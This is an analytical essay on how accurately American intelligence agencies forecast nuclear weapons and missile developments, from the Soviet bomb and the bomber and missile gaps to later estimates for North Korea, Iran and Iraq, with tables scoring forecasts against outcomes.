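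### The Soviet bomb

In 1946 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could produce an atomic device between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated this forecast in a report it issued in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. The test came about four years before the most probable date and about ten months before the earliest possible date. The second error is worse, because an earliest possible date is supposed to allow for surprises.

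Others in Washington made less accurate predictions. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime American bomb project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought it would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

The agencies had little direct evidence. They reasoned largely from how long the American project had taken and from guesses about how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain. They did not know how much Soviet spies had learned, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American plutonium design. The historian Vince Houghton blames poor organisation. According to Jackson's summary of his argument in *Book Review Roundtable*, intelligence on the German bomb project had succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, whereas nobody had similar control over intelligence on the Soviet Union.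 That may explain why the agencies collected so little, but it is less clear that a unified effort under Groves would have forecast an earlier date, given what he believed.

Within a year the agencies were making the opposite mistake and overestimating the Soviet arsenal. In August 1950 the CIA estimated in a memorandum that the Soviet Union had 25 bombs it could use against the United States. Garthoff notes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a study of the CIA's Cold War record, that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons in 1950. The agencies had forecast that April that it would have 200 bombs by mid-1954, and in November they raised the figure to 245. Yusuf calls even the lower number a gross overestimate. The April forecast mattered because NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of the period, used it to mark 1954 as a year of great danger.

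Garthoff thinks estimators in these years leaned towards the worst plausible case because they believed an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. The surprise of the Soviet atomic test in 1949 must have strengthened that belief.

### China in 1964

On 26 August 1964, American intelligence agencies issued a special estimate, CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), on whether China would test a bomb within months. Overhead photographs taken earlier that month showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, in China's western desert, and bunkers and instrument sites under construction around it. The analysts were now sure this was a nuclear test site and thought it could be ready in about two months.

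They nevertheless judged that the test would come after the end of the year, because they did not think China had enough material for a bomb. The only Chinese reactor they had found that could make plutonium was a small one at Baotou. They believed it had started up in late 1963 at the earliest and that China would need at least another 18 months to produce a device, so a test could not come before mid-1965. They admitted that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site so far ahead of a bomb, but explained that Lop Nor was remote and that Chinese programmes often progressed unevenly. They also admitted that China might have a second source of material, since they had photographed only about half of the places where a reactor could be.

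China tested its bomb on 16 October, 51 days after the estimate. The bomb used highly enriched uranium rather than plutonium from Baotou. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) draws on declassified records to describe how this startled American officials. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts knew about but had described in August as incomplete. In 1963 the CIA had expected China to have highly enriched uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more probably in 1968 or 1969.

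An estimate from fourteen months earlier, CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), had been more accurate. The agencies thought a Chinese test was possible by early 1964 but more likely in "late 1964 or beyond". This was partly luck, because they assumed that the bomb would use plutonium from Baotou, which it did not, and that the reactor there might have been running since 1962. Later photographs suggested that the reactor had started more recently, so the analysts moved the expected test date later, which made the forecast less accurate.

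The Air Force had been right earlier, when it dissented from an estimate the CIA drafted in December 1962. The draft put the test "some years" after 1963, while the Air Force forecast 1963 or 1964. The board that approved estimates never completed the draft, preferring to wait for more evidence.

The government did not rely on the August estimate alone. On 29 September 1964, 17 days before the test, the State Department announced that a Chinese test was coming, to soften its effect on world opinion. After the test, President Johnson said that it was "no surprise".

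### How many countries would follow?

President Kennedy made the best-known forecast of nuclear spread at a press conference in March 1963, when he said there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states in the 1970s. In the mid-1970s there were seven, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has weapons, and India, which tested a device in 1974. There are nine today, not counting South Africa, which built a few bombs and then dismantled them.

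A month before Kennedy spoke, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given him a list of eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, but only China and Israel did so within the ten years. India's test came about a year after the deadline, and South Africa built its weapons later still. The other four never built any.

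The secret estimate of June 1963 was more careful. The agencies again named eight countries, replacing Australia and South Africa with Canada and Italy, and estimated how long each would need to test a device if it decided to.

| Country | Time needed, as estimated in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 to 2 years after a decision | Built no weapons |
| Israel | 2 to 3 years | Had two weapons by June 1967 |
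| Sweden | 2 to 3 years | Built no weapons |
| West Germany | 4 to 5 years | Built no weapons |
| India | 4 to 5 years | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Italy | 5 to 6 years | Built no weapons |
| Japan | 5 to 6 years | Built no weapons |
| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |

These were conditional forecasts, and most cannot be scored because the countries never decided to build a bomb. But the agencies also forecast unconditionally that nuclear weapons would not spread widely in the next ten years. Yusuf overlooks this forecast in treating the estimate as a repeat of McNamara's warning. The agencies thought that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try to build a bomb. They expected the other six to hold back because of domestic opposition, cost or the lack of a strong motive.

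They had reached this view only recently. In June 1957, in their first estimate of the problem, they had thought it nearly certain that more countries would get the bomb within a decade. This was technically correct, since France, China and Israel all did. But in the same estimate they gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb and thought Sweden was likely to build one, according to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

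*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022) measured how accuracy changed by scoring nearly 200 American judgements, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether particular countries sought or would seek nuclear weapons. A judgement counted as correct if the analysts had given better than even odds to something that happened within the stated period, or worse than even odds to something that did not. Close to 80 per cent were correct overall. According to the study's online appendix, the rate was 39 per cent in 1957, 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960, and it stayed above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963. When the analysts expressed certainty, they were right in 6 of 14 cases in 1957 and 1958, and in 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

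Miller thinks the agencies improved by learning from their mistakes. After the 1958 estimate, they reviewed what information they had lacked and asked embassies for more reporting, especially on certain countries. For those countries, the average Brier score fell from 0.520, about twice as bad as answering "50 per cent" every time, to 0.065. New spy satellites probably didn't cause the improvement, because they mostly photographed countries outside this group and could not show what a government intended. The improvement also came before Kennedy took office and gave the subject more attention.

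The evidence is good, though the sample is smaller than it looks. The judgements come from only seven estimates, which repeatedly cover the same countries, with 20 judgements each on West Germany and Japan. An analyst who correctly decided that Japan was not interested in nuclear weapons could be counted as right several times. About a fifth of the judgements were too vague to score. The study also measures whether analysts knew what governments wanted, which is a separate skill from predicting the date of a nuclear test.

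Forecasts became pessimistic again after India's nuclear test in 1974. A 1975 CIA study found "no hope of preventing nuclear proliferation" and listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build nuclear explosives. Two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, did so. The list did not include Iraq or North Korea, which now has nuclear weapons.

### Programmes that governments hid

The agencies did worst when a government was hiding its work, and Israel is the clearest example from the 1960s. In January 1961 American officials completed a review of why they had been slow to detect the Israeli programme, but they were still uncertain three years later. An estimate from October 1964 judged that Israel's leaders had probably not yet decided to develop nuclear weapons. *New Release Reports Country-by-Country Nuclear Capabilities, Fresh Data on Global Proliferation Trends* (Burr,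 2012) contrasts that estimate with research by the historian Avner Cohen, who dates the basic decisions to 1962.

The agencies were doubtful partly because they believed Israel had no plant for separating plutonium from reactor fuel. They thought it would need two years to build one and two more to make a bomb that an aircraft could carry, which put the earliest date at late 1968. By Cohen's account, Israel had two weapons by June 1967. As with China, the analysts had calculated a date from the facilities they knew about. Judgements about Israel also became less accurate after 1958, an exception to the improvement that Miller found.

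The failure over Iraq had larger consequences. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies believed Iraq was years away from a bomb. After the war, international inspectors found a much larger programme than anyone outside had suspected. Part of it enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and later abandoned. Analysts had not expected Iraq to choose it.

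In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite error. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme around the end of 1998, when UN inspectors left. They estimated that Iraq could have a bomb between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it obtained the fissile material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it found the evidence unconvincing. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that the programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to revive it.

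The earlier surprise helped cause the later mistake. Analysts knew that Iraq had once hidden a huge programme from them, so when they found little evidence of a new one, many took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding it well. With that reasoning, a search that found nothing could not prove them wrong. Lord Butler's 2004 official review of British intelligence also found a tendency to overreact to previous errors.

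Researchers disagree about whether these errors lean in one direction. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo sees Iraq's missing weapons as the latest in decades of American overestimates. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American failures to predict weapons programmes, describes a mix of overestimates and underestimates. The cases here fit that mixed record better. Analysts in the 1950s overestimated how many industrial countries wanted the bomb, but they underestimated how far the Soviet Union, China, Israel and, before 1991, Iraq had got in secret.

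### Did the warnings stop the spread?

Defenders of the gloomy forecasts can argue that the predictions failed because governments acted on them. Kennedy's figure was a warning about what might happen if test-ban talks failed, and McNamara's memorandum compared the spread of weapons with and without a test ban. Late in 1963 the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said that China accounted for 95 per cent of the American interest in a non-proliferation agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. The United States also offered its allies protection, and analysts had argued since 1957 that giving West Germany access to American weapons in wartime could keep it from building its own.

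This is a real example of the problem Smith raised, in which a forecast leads people to prevent what it predicts. The evidence is strongest for West Germany. According to the appendix to Miller's study, American opposition was important in keeping West Germany non-nuclear, but the American estimators of 1960 and 1961 did not mention it.

The reply is less convincing for the estimates of 1957 and 1958. Many of their errors concerned countries such as Canada, Belgium and Italy, which had little interest in a bomb to begin with. The test ban that Kennedy secured in August 1963 still allowed underground tests, and in 1964 the agencies thought it would not be a serious technical obstacle to a small weapons programme.

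Acting on a forecast does not always make the world safer. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials have shared one view of nuclear history for so long that they mostly propose doing more of the same, or doing it faster. In 2002 Congress asked for the Iraq estimate before voting on whether to authorise a war. The war went ahead, and the estimate turned out to be wrong.

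## Why were estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles so far off?

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies were fairly good at judging what nuclear bombers and missiles Soviet engineers could build and when, but much worse at judging how many the Soviet Union would deploy. From 1955 to 1961 they forecast far too many bombers and missiles that could reach the United States, and from 1963 they forecast too few missiles. In both periods they knew little about Soviet plans, so they estimated how many weapons Soviet leaders ought to want.

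### The bomber gap

Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 used to refuel other aircraft in flight. The projections led to a public outcry over a "bomber gap".

The agencies did not know how many bombers Soviet factories were making, and they misjudged how many the Soviet military thought it needed. The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. It then studied Soviet aircraft factories itself, using photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, and by 1958 the estimates had come down.

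American analysts also misjudged the Soviet Union's need for other aircraft. Soviet medium bombers could not easily reach the United States without refuelling, so the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would build a large tanker fleet. In 1954 they forecast 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviet air force, which had no experience of refuelling in flight, acquired about 70. They also expected the number of medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Soviet planners wanted these bombers for targets in Europe and Asia, including American bases close to Soviet borders. The analysts therefore overestimated the aircraft that threatened the United States and underestimated those that threatened its allies. Garthoff calls this "mirror-imaging", meaning that the analysts assumed Soviet planners shared American priorities.

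### Was Sputnik a surprise?

Engineers had taken satellites seriously for more than a decade before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. RAND's first report, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), was a study of how to build one. RAND projected an American launch in 1951, according to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (2017), an article in the CIA's own journal. The first American satellite went up in early 1958, but the delay is weak evidence about RAND's engineering judgement, because the US government did not seriously consider the idea until 1950 and did not start a satellite programme until 1955.

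The CIA's forecasts of a Soviet satellite were good. In December 1955 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. A month later the CIA's scientific office thought late 1956 or early 1957 was possible if the Soviet Union spared no effort. In March 1957 the agencies settled on 1957, and Smith later praised that forecast.

They had less success with the exact date. In July 1957 Allen Dulles, the CIA director, told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin to give even a probability for when the launch would happen. That month a Soviet scientist told a colleague that it would be in September or October. But on 30 September the CIA circulated a report, based on a conference in Washington, that left the impression that a launch was not imminent, and Sputnik was launched on the conference's last day.

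The public was surprised because almost nobody had told people that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first. A few senior members of Congress had been briefed, but most members had not, and one accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". President Eisenhower had known of the possibility for years. In 1955 his administration had chosen a new scientific rocket, Vanguard, which would not be ready before 1958, over an Army proposal that could have flown a year earlier. His advisers had warned him that launching the first satellite would bring prestige, but he did not think that mattered enough to hurry.

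CIA reviewers noticed in 1958 that this forecast was only conditional: "Yet we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." This is a little harsh, because the March estimate also said the Soviet Union would probably make a major effort to be first. The missile estimates were wrong because analysts assumed the Soviet Union would do whatever it was capable of doing.

### The missile gap

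CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (March 1957) admitted that US intelligence agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a warhead from one continent to another. The agencies reasoned from what the Soviet military would need, what Soviet scientists could do and what Soviet industry could make. They forecast that an ICBM could be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, the same dates they had given since 1954. This was close, since the Soviet Union began deploying ICBMs in about 1961.

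The forecast then got worse even though the evidence had improved. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and Sputnik followed. CIA's briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957) records that by December the agencies had made their forecast date about two years earlier, moving it to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Garthoff calls the reaction "somewhat panicked". The satellite alone was a weak reason for the change, since the agencies already expected one in 1957 when they forecast the later missile date. They also knew that a satellite can tolerate guidance errors that would make a missile miss its target. The launches did show that Soviet rockets were powerful enough for an ICBM.

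*The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), CIA's special estimate of that December, sets out the calculation of when the Soviet Union would have ten prototype missiles in the hands of trained crews. The analysts thought that the missile would need 20 to 50 test flights, and that the Soviet Union could work up to three or four a month. At that rate, 20 flights take five to seven months and 50 take twelve to seventeen. Counting from December 1957 gives a range from about mid-1958 to spring 1959, nearly the range the agencies published.

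The agencies then estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles a year after its first ten, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. That meant 100 by mid-1959 at the earliest and up to 500 by mid-1961. To check whether this was feasible, the analysts assumed that production would rise from six or seven missiles a month to 40 over about a year, and that Soviet factories would have to make more than 700 missiles to put 500 at launch sites. A steady rise would produce about 280 missiles in the first year, and another eleven months at 40 a month would bring the total past 700. The analysts also estimated the cost of the launch sites. One version, with 50 trains that each had more than 100 cars and carried ten missiles, would cost about $2.5 billion.

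The analysts' arithmetic was sound, but they had no evidence for their inputs. They wrote that they did not know which factories the Soviet Union was using, had no direct evidence of launch sites or of preparations for mass production, and had selected the 500-missile programme "arbitrarily". They had shown that the Soviet economy could afford 500 missiles, but that was no reason to expect the Soviet Union to build them. The conclusion was worded conditionally ("could probably"), but the agencies also wrote that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" capability as rapidly as possible, and they had defined "substantial" as 500 missiles. Together, these statements amount to a prediction.

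Some scientific advisers thought the agencies were being too cautious. In a memorandum to James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, Briber reported that "Kisty", almost certainly the chemist George Kistiakowsky, was sure the Soviet Union would have closer to 100 missiles than ten by the end of 1959 and agreed with the forecast of 500 in 1961 or 1962.

In a later estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies derived the number of missiles from American targets. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would let the Soviet Union severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. This was an estimate of how many missiles an attacker would need, not evidence that the Soviet Union was planning such an attack. According to the historian Lawrence Freedman, analysts often filled gaps in the evidence with an "American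 analogue". The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), citing his work, adds that the earlier overestimate of bombers might have taught them how little Soviet industry could produce.

### Reading a pause in testing

The first sign of error was a shortage of test flights. The agencies had pushed back by six months their estimate of when the first Soviet missiles would be operational, because they had detected only three more successful missile firings and one more satellite launch since December 1957 (CIA, 1959). But they still expected the Soviet Union to have 500 missiles two or three years after the first ones became operational.

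There was a long pause in Soviet ICBM testing in 1958 and 1959, and the agencies disagreed about what it meant. The Air Force thought that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it quickly. The CIA, the Army and the Navy thought that the missile still had unsolved problems. The pause was consistent with both explanations, but if the Air Force was right, analysts should also have been able to find the factories, railway lines and launch sites that a large deployment needs.

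In another estimate published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies reported that an "exhaustive re-examination" had not established Soviet ICBM production rates or identified any operational unit outside the test range. They still believed that mass production was under way, because firings had become more frequent since early 1959 and enough time had passed since the first tests. They advised planners to assume that the first missiles had been operational by 1 January 1960.

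By May 1961 the forecasts had come down, and CIA figures from that month show how far apart the agencies were.

| Agency | ICBMs in mid-1961 | ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 50 to 100, after a downward revision | 400, before the revision |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| Actual | 4 | No more than 209 |

The Army and Navy were the most accurate, but even their figure for mid-1961 was more than ten times too high. Their figure for mid-1963 was close to 209, the number of launchers at which Soviet deployment levelled off between 1963 and 1965. The Air Force was the least accurate. In June 1961 it still forecast up to 1,450 missiles by mid-1966, a number the Soviet Union did not reach until 1971.

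The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, so high estimates of Soviet forces strengthened its case for more money, while the Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. Garthoff thinks the CIA was the agency least influenced by such interests. But budget interests cannot explain all of the error, because the State Department bought no missiles and its analysts' estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's.

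Satellite photographs showed during 1961 that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its first ICBM, the bulky SS-6, and was waiting for a better design. In September the agencies cut their estimates sharply. The March 1957 forecast had been right about when the Soviet Union would have a working ICBM, but the later estimates were wrong because they assumed that Soviet leaders would mass-produce the first one that worked.

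While the agencies were overestimating ICBMs, they were underestimating the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, as they had underestimated medium bombers. In 1960 they thought the Soviet Union needed 250 launchers for these missiles, but the total reached 709. Their forecast was not accurate until March 1963, when they predicted 700 to 750 launchers. By then they could count about 600 finished and 75 under construction.

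### Too few missiles

After 1961 the agencies could count Soviet launchers from photographs, and their figures were accurate for the current year and the next one or two, but not for longer forecasts. The table uses Garthoff's figures, except for the 1972 outcome, which comes from an American count of Soviet forces published by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | ICBM launchers forecast | Outcome |
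|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 1969 | 400 to 700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400 to 700 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | Mid-1970 | 500 to 800 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | Mid-1971 | 800 to 1,100 | About 1,450 |
| October 1967 | 1972 | 1,000 to 1,300 | 1,527 |

The actual number was above the top of the estimated range every time. The Air Force dissented from the 1964 estimate and gave a higher range, 600 to 900, which was also too low.

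A launch site takes a year or two to build, so photographs gave about that much warning. To forecast further ahead, analysts had to judge what Soviet leaders wanted. In a special estimate of November 1961, reprinted by Garthoff, they asked whether the Soviet Union would seek enough missiles to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike, only enough to destroy cities, or something in between. They expected it to have "several hundred" ICBMs between 1964 and 1967, and suggested that this would be enough for deterrence. By mid-1967 it had nearly 700 and was quickly adding more.

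Later estimates relied on the same idea of sufficiency. In 1964 the agencies agreed, without dissent, that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American total of missiles and bombers. In 1966 the Air Force objected that the Soviet Union would seek at least equal numbers. Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates, finds the reluctance to accept this hard to understand. The United States also said it wanted only to deter an attack, yet it was building more than 1,000 ICBMs. Analysts had been wrong in the 1950s to assume that Soviet planners shared American priorities, but in the 1960s they should have expected the Soviets to want as many missiles as the Americans had.

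Accurate short-term figures may have hidden the problem. Analysts could not see that a forecast for 1970 was too low until the number of launchers passed the top of its range, and by then they had made several more forecasts in the same way. Kay Oliver, the CIA's chief historian, writes in her introduction to Steury (1996), *Intentions and Capabilities*, that by the mid-1960s the agencies were rapidly getting better at describing Soviet forces and what they would look like a few years later. Her claim holds for forecasts one or two years ahead, but not for those five years ahead.

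These errors damaged the estimators' standing. Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* describes how the 1967 estimate gave much higher numbers for the mid-1970s than the 1966 one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the inconsistency against Robert McNamara, who trusted the estimates, when they argued for new weapons. The estimators became more cautious. In 1969 the CIA declined to give a maximum, and in 1970 the agencies offered alternative forces ranging from 1,350 to 2,100 launchers. The eventual total of 1,601 fell inside that range, but Garthoff thinks the range was too wide to be very useful. A 1972 arms agreement had also frozen the number of launchers, so the outcome did not depend on Soviet plans alone. In 1973 the CIA's director abolished the office that wrote the estimates.

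### Did the agencies always underestimate?

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter used this record in the 1970s to argue that American agencies consistently underestimated Soviet strength. He was attacking a popular theory of the arms race, in which American officials exaggerated the Soviet threat and built too many weapons, which provoked the Soviet Union into building more. He also thought the phrase "arms race" misled people about the relationship between the two countries. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, reports this view but thinks the public had some reason to believe in a race, because each country treated the other as its main enemy and watched its weapons programmes closely.

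An article in The New York Review of Books replied that the previous twenty years showed the opposite. It argued that the Soviet threat had rarely turned out greater than the agencies' "worst case", and that officials drove the arms race by treating the worst case as the likely one.

Wohlstetter was right about ICBMs in the 1960s. If the top of each range counts as the worst case, the Soviet Union exceeded it in all five forecasts in the table. He could also have cited the medium bombers and the shorter-range missiles. But his claim does not hold for the heavy bombers or for the ICBM estimates of 1957 to 1961, which were too high by much larger factors. The December 1957 estimate for mid-1961 was 125 times the real number, while the worst of the 1960s forecasts in the table was too low by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

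Launcher counts are also an incomplete measure of strength. The Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM launchers in 1969, but the United States had by then stopped adding launchers and was preparing to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. In 1980 the United States had about 9,200 warheads and bombs on its long-range forces and the Soviet Union had about 6,000. An analyst could therefore have underestimated Soviet launchers without underestimating the overall Soviet position. Garthoff's figures also weaken the claim that the Soviet build-up was exceptional. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers from 1968 to 1972, and the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that.

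### When the dispute moved to technology

Once satellite photographs made it possible to count launchers, the main arguments were about things photographs could not show, such as a missile's accuracy or the number of its warheads. In 1968 the estimators judged that the SS-9, a large Soviet ICBM, did not carry separately aimed warheads, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency disagreed. In 1969, while the administration was seeking money for a missile defence, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the SS-9 had such warheads or soon would. The estimators kept their judgement but, under pressure, printed the opposing views in footnotes. Congress approved the missile defence that year. According to Garthoff, the first Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads became operational in 1975.

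In the 1970s many American officials feared that accurate new Soviet missiles could destroy American ICBMs in their silos. Team B, an outside panel the CIA invited to challenge its estimates in 1976, overestimated the accuracy of two of these missiles. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the physicist Pavel Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what the Soviet ICBM force could do, and that the danger never existed.

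Misjudging Soviet intentions could also lead analysts to misjudge Soviet technology. American analysts were puzzled that the Soviet Union spent heavily on air defences that would not have stopped American long-range bombers. Some in the Air Force and the Defense Department wrongly concluded that one of these systems, the SA-5, must secretly be able to shoot down missiles, because its high-altitude range made no sense against the way American bombers would attack. Garthoff argues that Soviet planners were also defending against the air forces of the NATO countries and others around their borders.

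## How did later missile forecasts for North Korea, Iran and China turn out?

After the Cold War, American agencies had to forecast which new countries would build missiles able to reach the United States. Through the 1990s, most of the dates they forecast for North Korea and Iran were too early, but in 2017 their date for a North Korean missile was too late. For China, they first forecast too many nuclear warheads and later too few.

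### Three forecasts, 1995 to 1999

In November 1995, US intelligence agencies predicted in National Intelligence Estimate 95-19 that over the next 15 years no country outside the five declared nuclear powers would "develop or otherwise acquire" a ballistic missile that could threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states. The forecast excluded Alaska and Hawaii, the states closest to North Korea. The chairman of the council that produces these estimates had said publicly that North Korea's planned Taepo Dong-2 missile might reach Alaska.

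In *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), Congress's auditors at GAO checked the estimate against five standards drawn from the published views of intelligence officials and commissions. They did not try to judge whether it would come true. GAO found that the main judgement implied complete certainty, although the estimate also mentioned "substantial uncertainties" and gaps in its information. The estimate did not state its assumptions, including that no country would sell an ICBM and that developing one takes about five years of flight tests. It also did not explore less likely futures, such as a collapse of export controls. GAO credited the estimate with including 12 dissents and listing what the agencies did not know.

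Republicans in Congress were still dissatisfied, and Congress set up a nine-member commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In July 1998 it reported unanimously that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. It added that the United States might not learn of the decision for several of those years. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) argued that these countries could buy foreign help, were good at hiding their work, and would accept missiles far less safe and accurate than American ones. It also judged that North Korea had deployed a medium-range missile, the No Dong, long before the American government noticed.

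On 31 August 1998, less than seven weeks later, North Korea launched a Taepo Dong-1. The agencies had expected a two-stage medium-range missile, but it also carried a third stage and a small satellite. The third stage failed and the satellite never reached orbit, but the surprise made the commission's warning much more persuasive.

The agencies' next full estimate came in September 1999. Its public summary, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), looked ahead to 2015 and graded the countries whose ICBMs might threaten the United States by then. It rated a threat from Russia, China and North Korea as most likely, one from Iran as probable and one from Iraq as no more than possible.

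The agencies also assessed their own 1994 forecast of North Korean missiles. They had expected the Taepo Dong-1 to fly as early as 1994 and the larger Taepo Dong-2 a few years later. They admitted that these dates were years too early and that the third stage had completely surprised them. But they claimed to have correctly predicted when North Korea would have a missile with the potential to reach ICBM range. This claim is generous, because they had expected a different missile to do it, and the one that flew had failed. Similarly, when they forecast China's first bomb, they got the date about right but assumed the wrong material.

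### "Could" and "likely"

Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer responsible for the 1999 estimate, explained its method to a Senate subcommittee. He said earlier intelligence reports had focused on the most likely outcomes, while the Rumsfeld Commission had considered only what a country could do (Walpole, 2000, *Statement for the Record*). He thought an honest analysis needed both. The table shows how much the results of the two approaches differed.

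| Country | What it "could" do | What analysts thought likely | What happened by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Convert the Taepo Dong-1 into an ICBM with a light payload | Most expected a Taepo Dong-2 test in 1999, unless politics delayed it | The Taepo Dong-2 failed in 2006; a rocket derived from it orbited a satellite in 2012 |
| Iran | Test an ICBM with a heavier payload in the second half of the 2000s | Most expected an ICBM test before 2015; a few gave it less than an even chance | Orbited a satellite in 2009, but tested no ICBM |
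| Iraq | Test an ICBM with a heavier payload in the second half of the 2000s | Most thought a test before 2015 unlikely | Tested no ICBM |

Some analysts objected in the estimate itself that giving so much prominence to what countries could do would make implausible developments seem more credible. Greg Thielmann, a former senior official in the State Department's intelligence bureau, agreed. His 2003 article *Rumsfeld Reprise?* points out that the section on Iraq said the country could test a light ICBM "in a few years", although nobody expected it to. Critics who doubted that North Korea's Taepo Dong-1 was an intercontinental weapon called it the "golf ball of death". The estimate mentioned only deep in the text that the missile's payload was probably too light for an early nuclear weapon.

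The estimate also dated threats from an earlier milestone. Previous estimates had used initial operational capability, but this one used the first successful flight test, which by Walpole's account brought the dates forward by a few years. He reasoned that a country with one or two barely tested missiles could already use them as a threat. Thielmann complained that the new milestone was vague, since it was unclear whether one test would give the country any confidence in its missile. Walpole's argument looks better in hindsight, because North Korea's ICBMs affected American policy in 2017 after only a few flights. But a forecaster who moves the milestone forward should say so whenever the new dates are compared with old ones, or readers will think the threat has accelerated.

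### How the three forecasts scored

North Korea first tested an ICBM, the Hwasong-14, on 4 July 2017. Iran had not tested one by February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with it.

| Forecast | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 95-19 | No new country with a missile able to reach the 48 states or Canada by late 2010 | Correct |
| Rumsfeld Commission | North Korea and Iran could have one about five years after deciding to | Cannot be scored without a date for the decision; if that was 1998 or earlier, wrong by at least 14 years for North Korea and 22 for Iran |
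| 1999 NIE | By 2015, North Korea most likely, Iran probably, Iraq possibly | Right order; North Korea two years late, Iran wrong, "possibly" unscorable |

NIE 95-19 did best, but GAO's criticism that it overstated its certainty still stands. A forecaster who is certain and correct gets a Brier score of 0, and one who says 90 per cent gets 0.01. Had a new country built an ICBM by 2010, the scores would have been 1 and 0.81. Claiming certainty instead of 90 per cent therefore improved the score by only 0.01 and risked worsening it by 0.19. One of the assumptions GAO identified, that a country would need five years of flight tests, also proved wrong for North Korea, whose Hwasong-14 worked on its first flight.

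Whether the 1999 estimate was right about North Korea depends on what counts as the arrival of an ICBM threat. If the 2012 satellite launch counts, the forecast came true three years before its deadline. The agencies had encouraged this reading by treating satellite launchers as potential ICBMs. But putting a satellite into orbit does not test a re-entry vehicle, which protects a warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere.

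The State Department's intelligence bureau made perhaps the best forecast of the period. In February 2001 its acting head told the Senate that, of the countries seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten American territory with them that decade, and only if it ended its pause in testing. North Korea ended the pause in 2006 but had no working ICBM by 2010. The same bureau also correctly dissented from the 2002 estimate on Iraq's nuclear programme.

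### The argument over the Rumsfeld Commission

The commission's defenders think the 1995 estimate was the real failure. In *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, lists the complaints against the estimate, including that it played down foreign help, satellite launchers and possible missile sales. Heritage also suggests that the agencies merely answered a loaded question, which is a fair objection because the question left out Alaska and Hawaii. North Korea's 1998 launch supported the complaint about satellite launchers, though nobody is known to have sold an ICBM.

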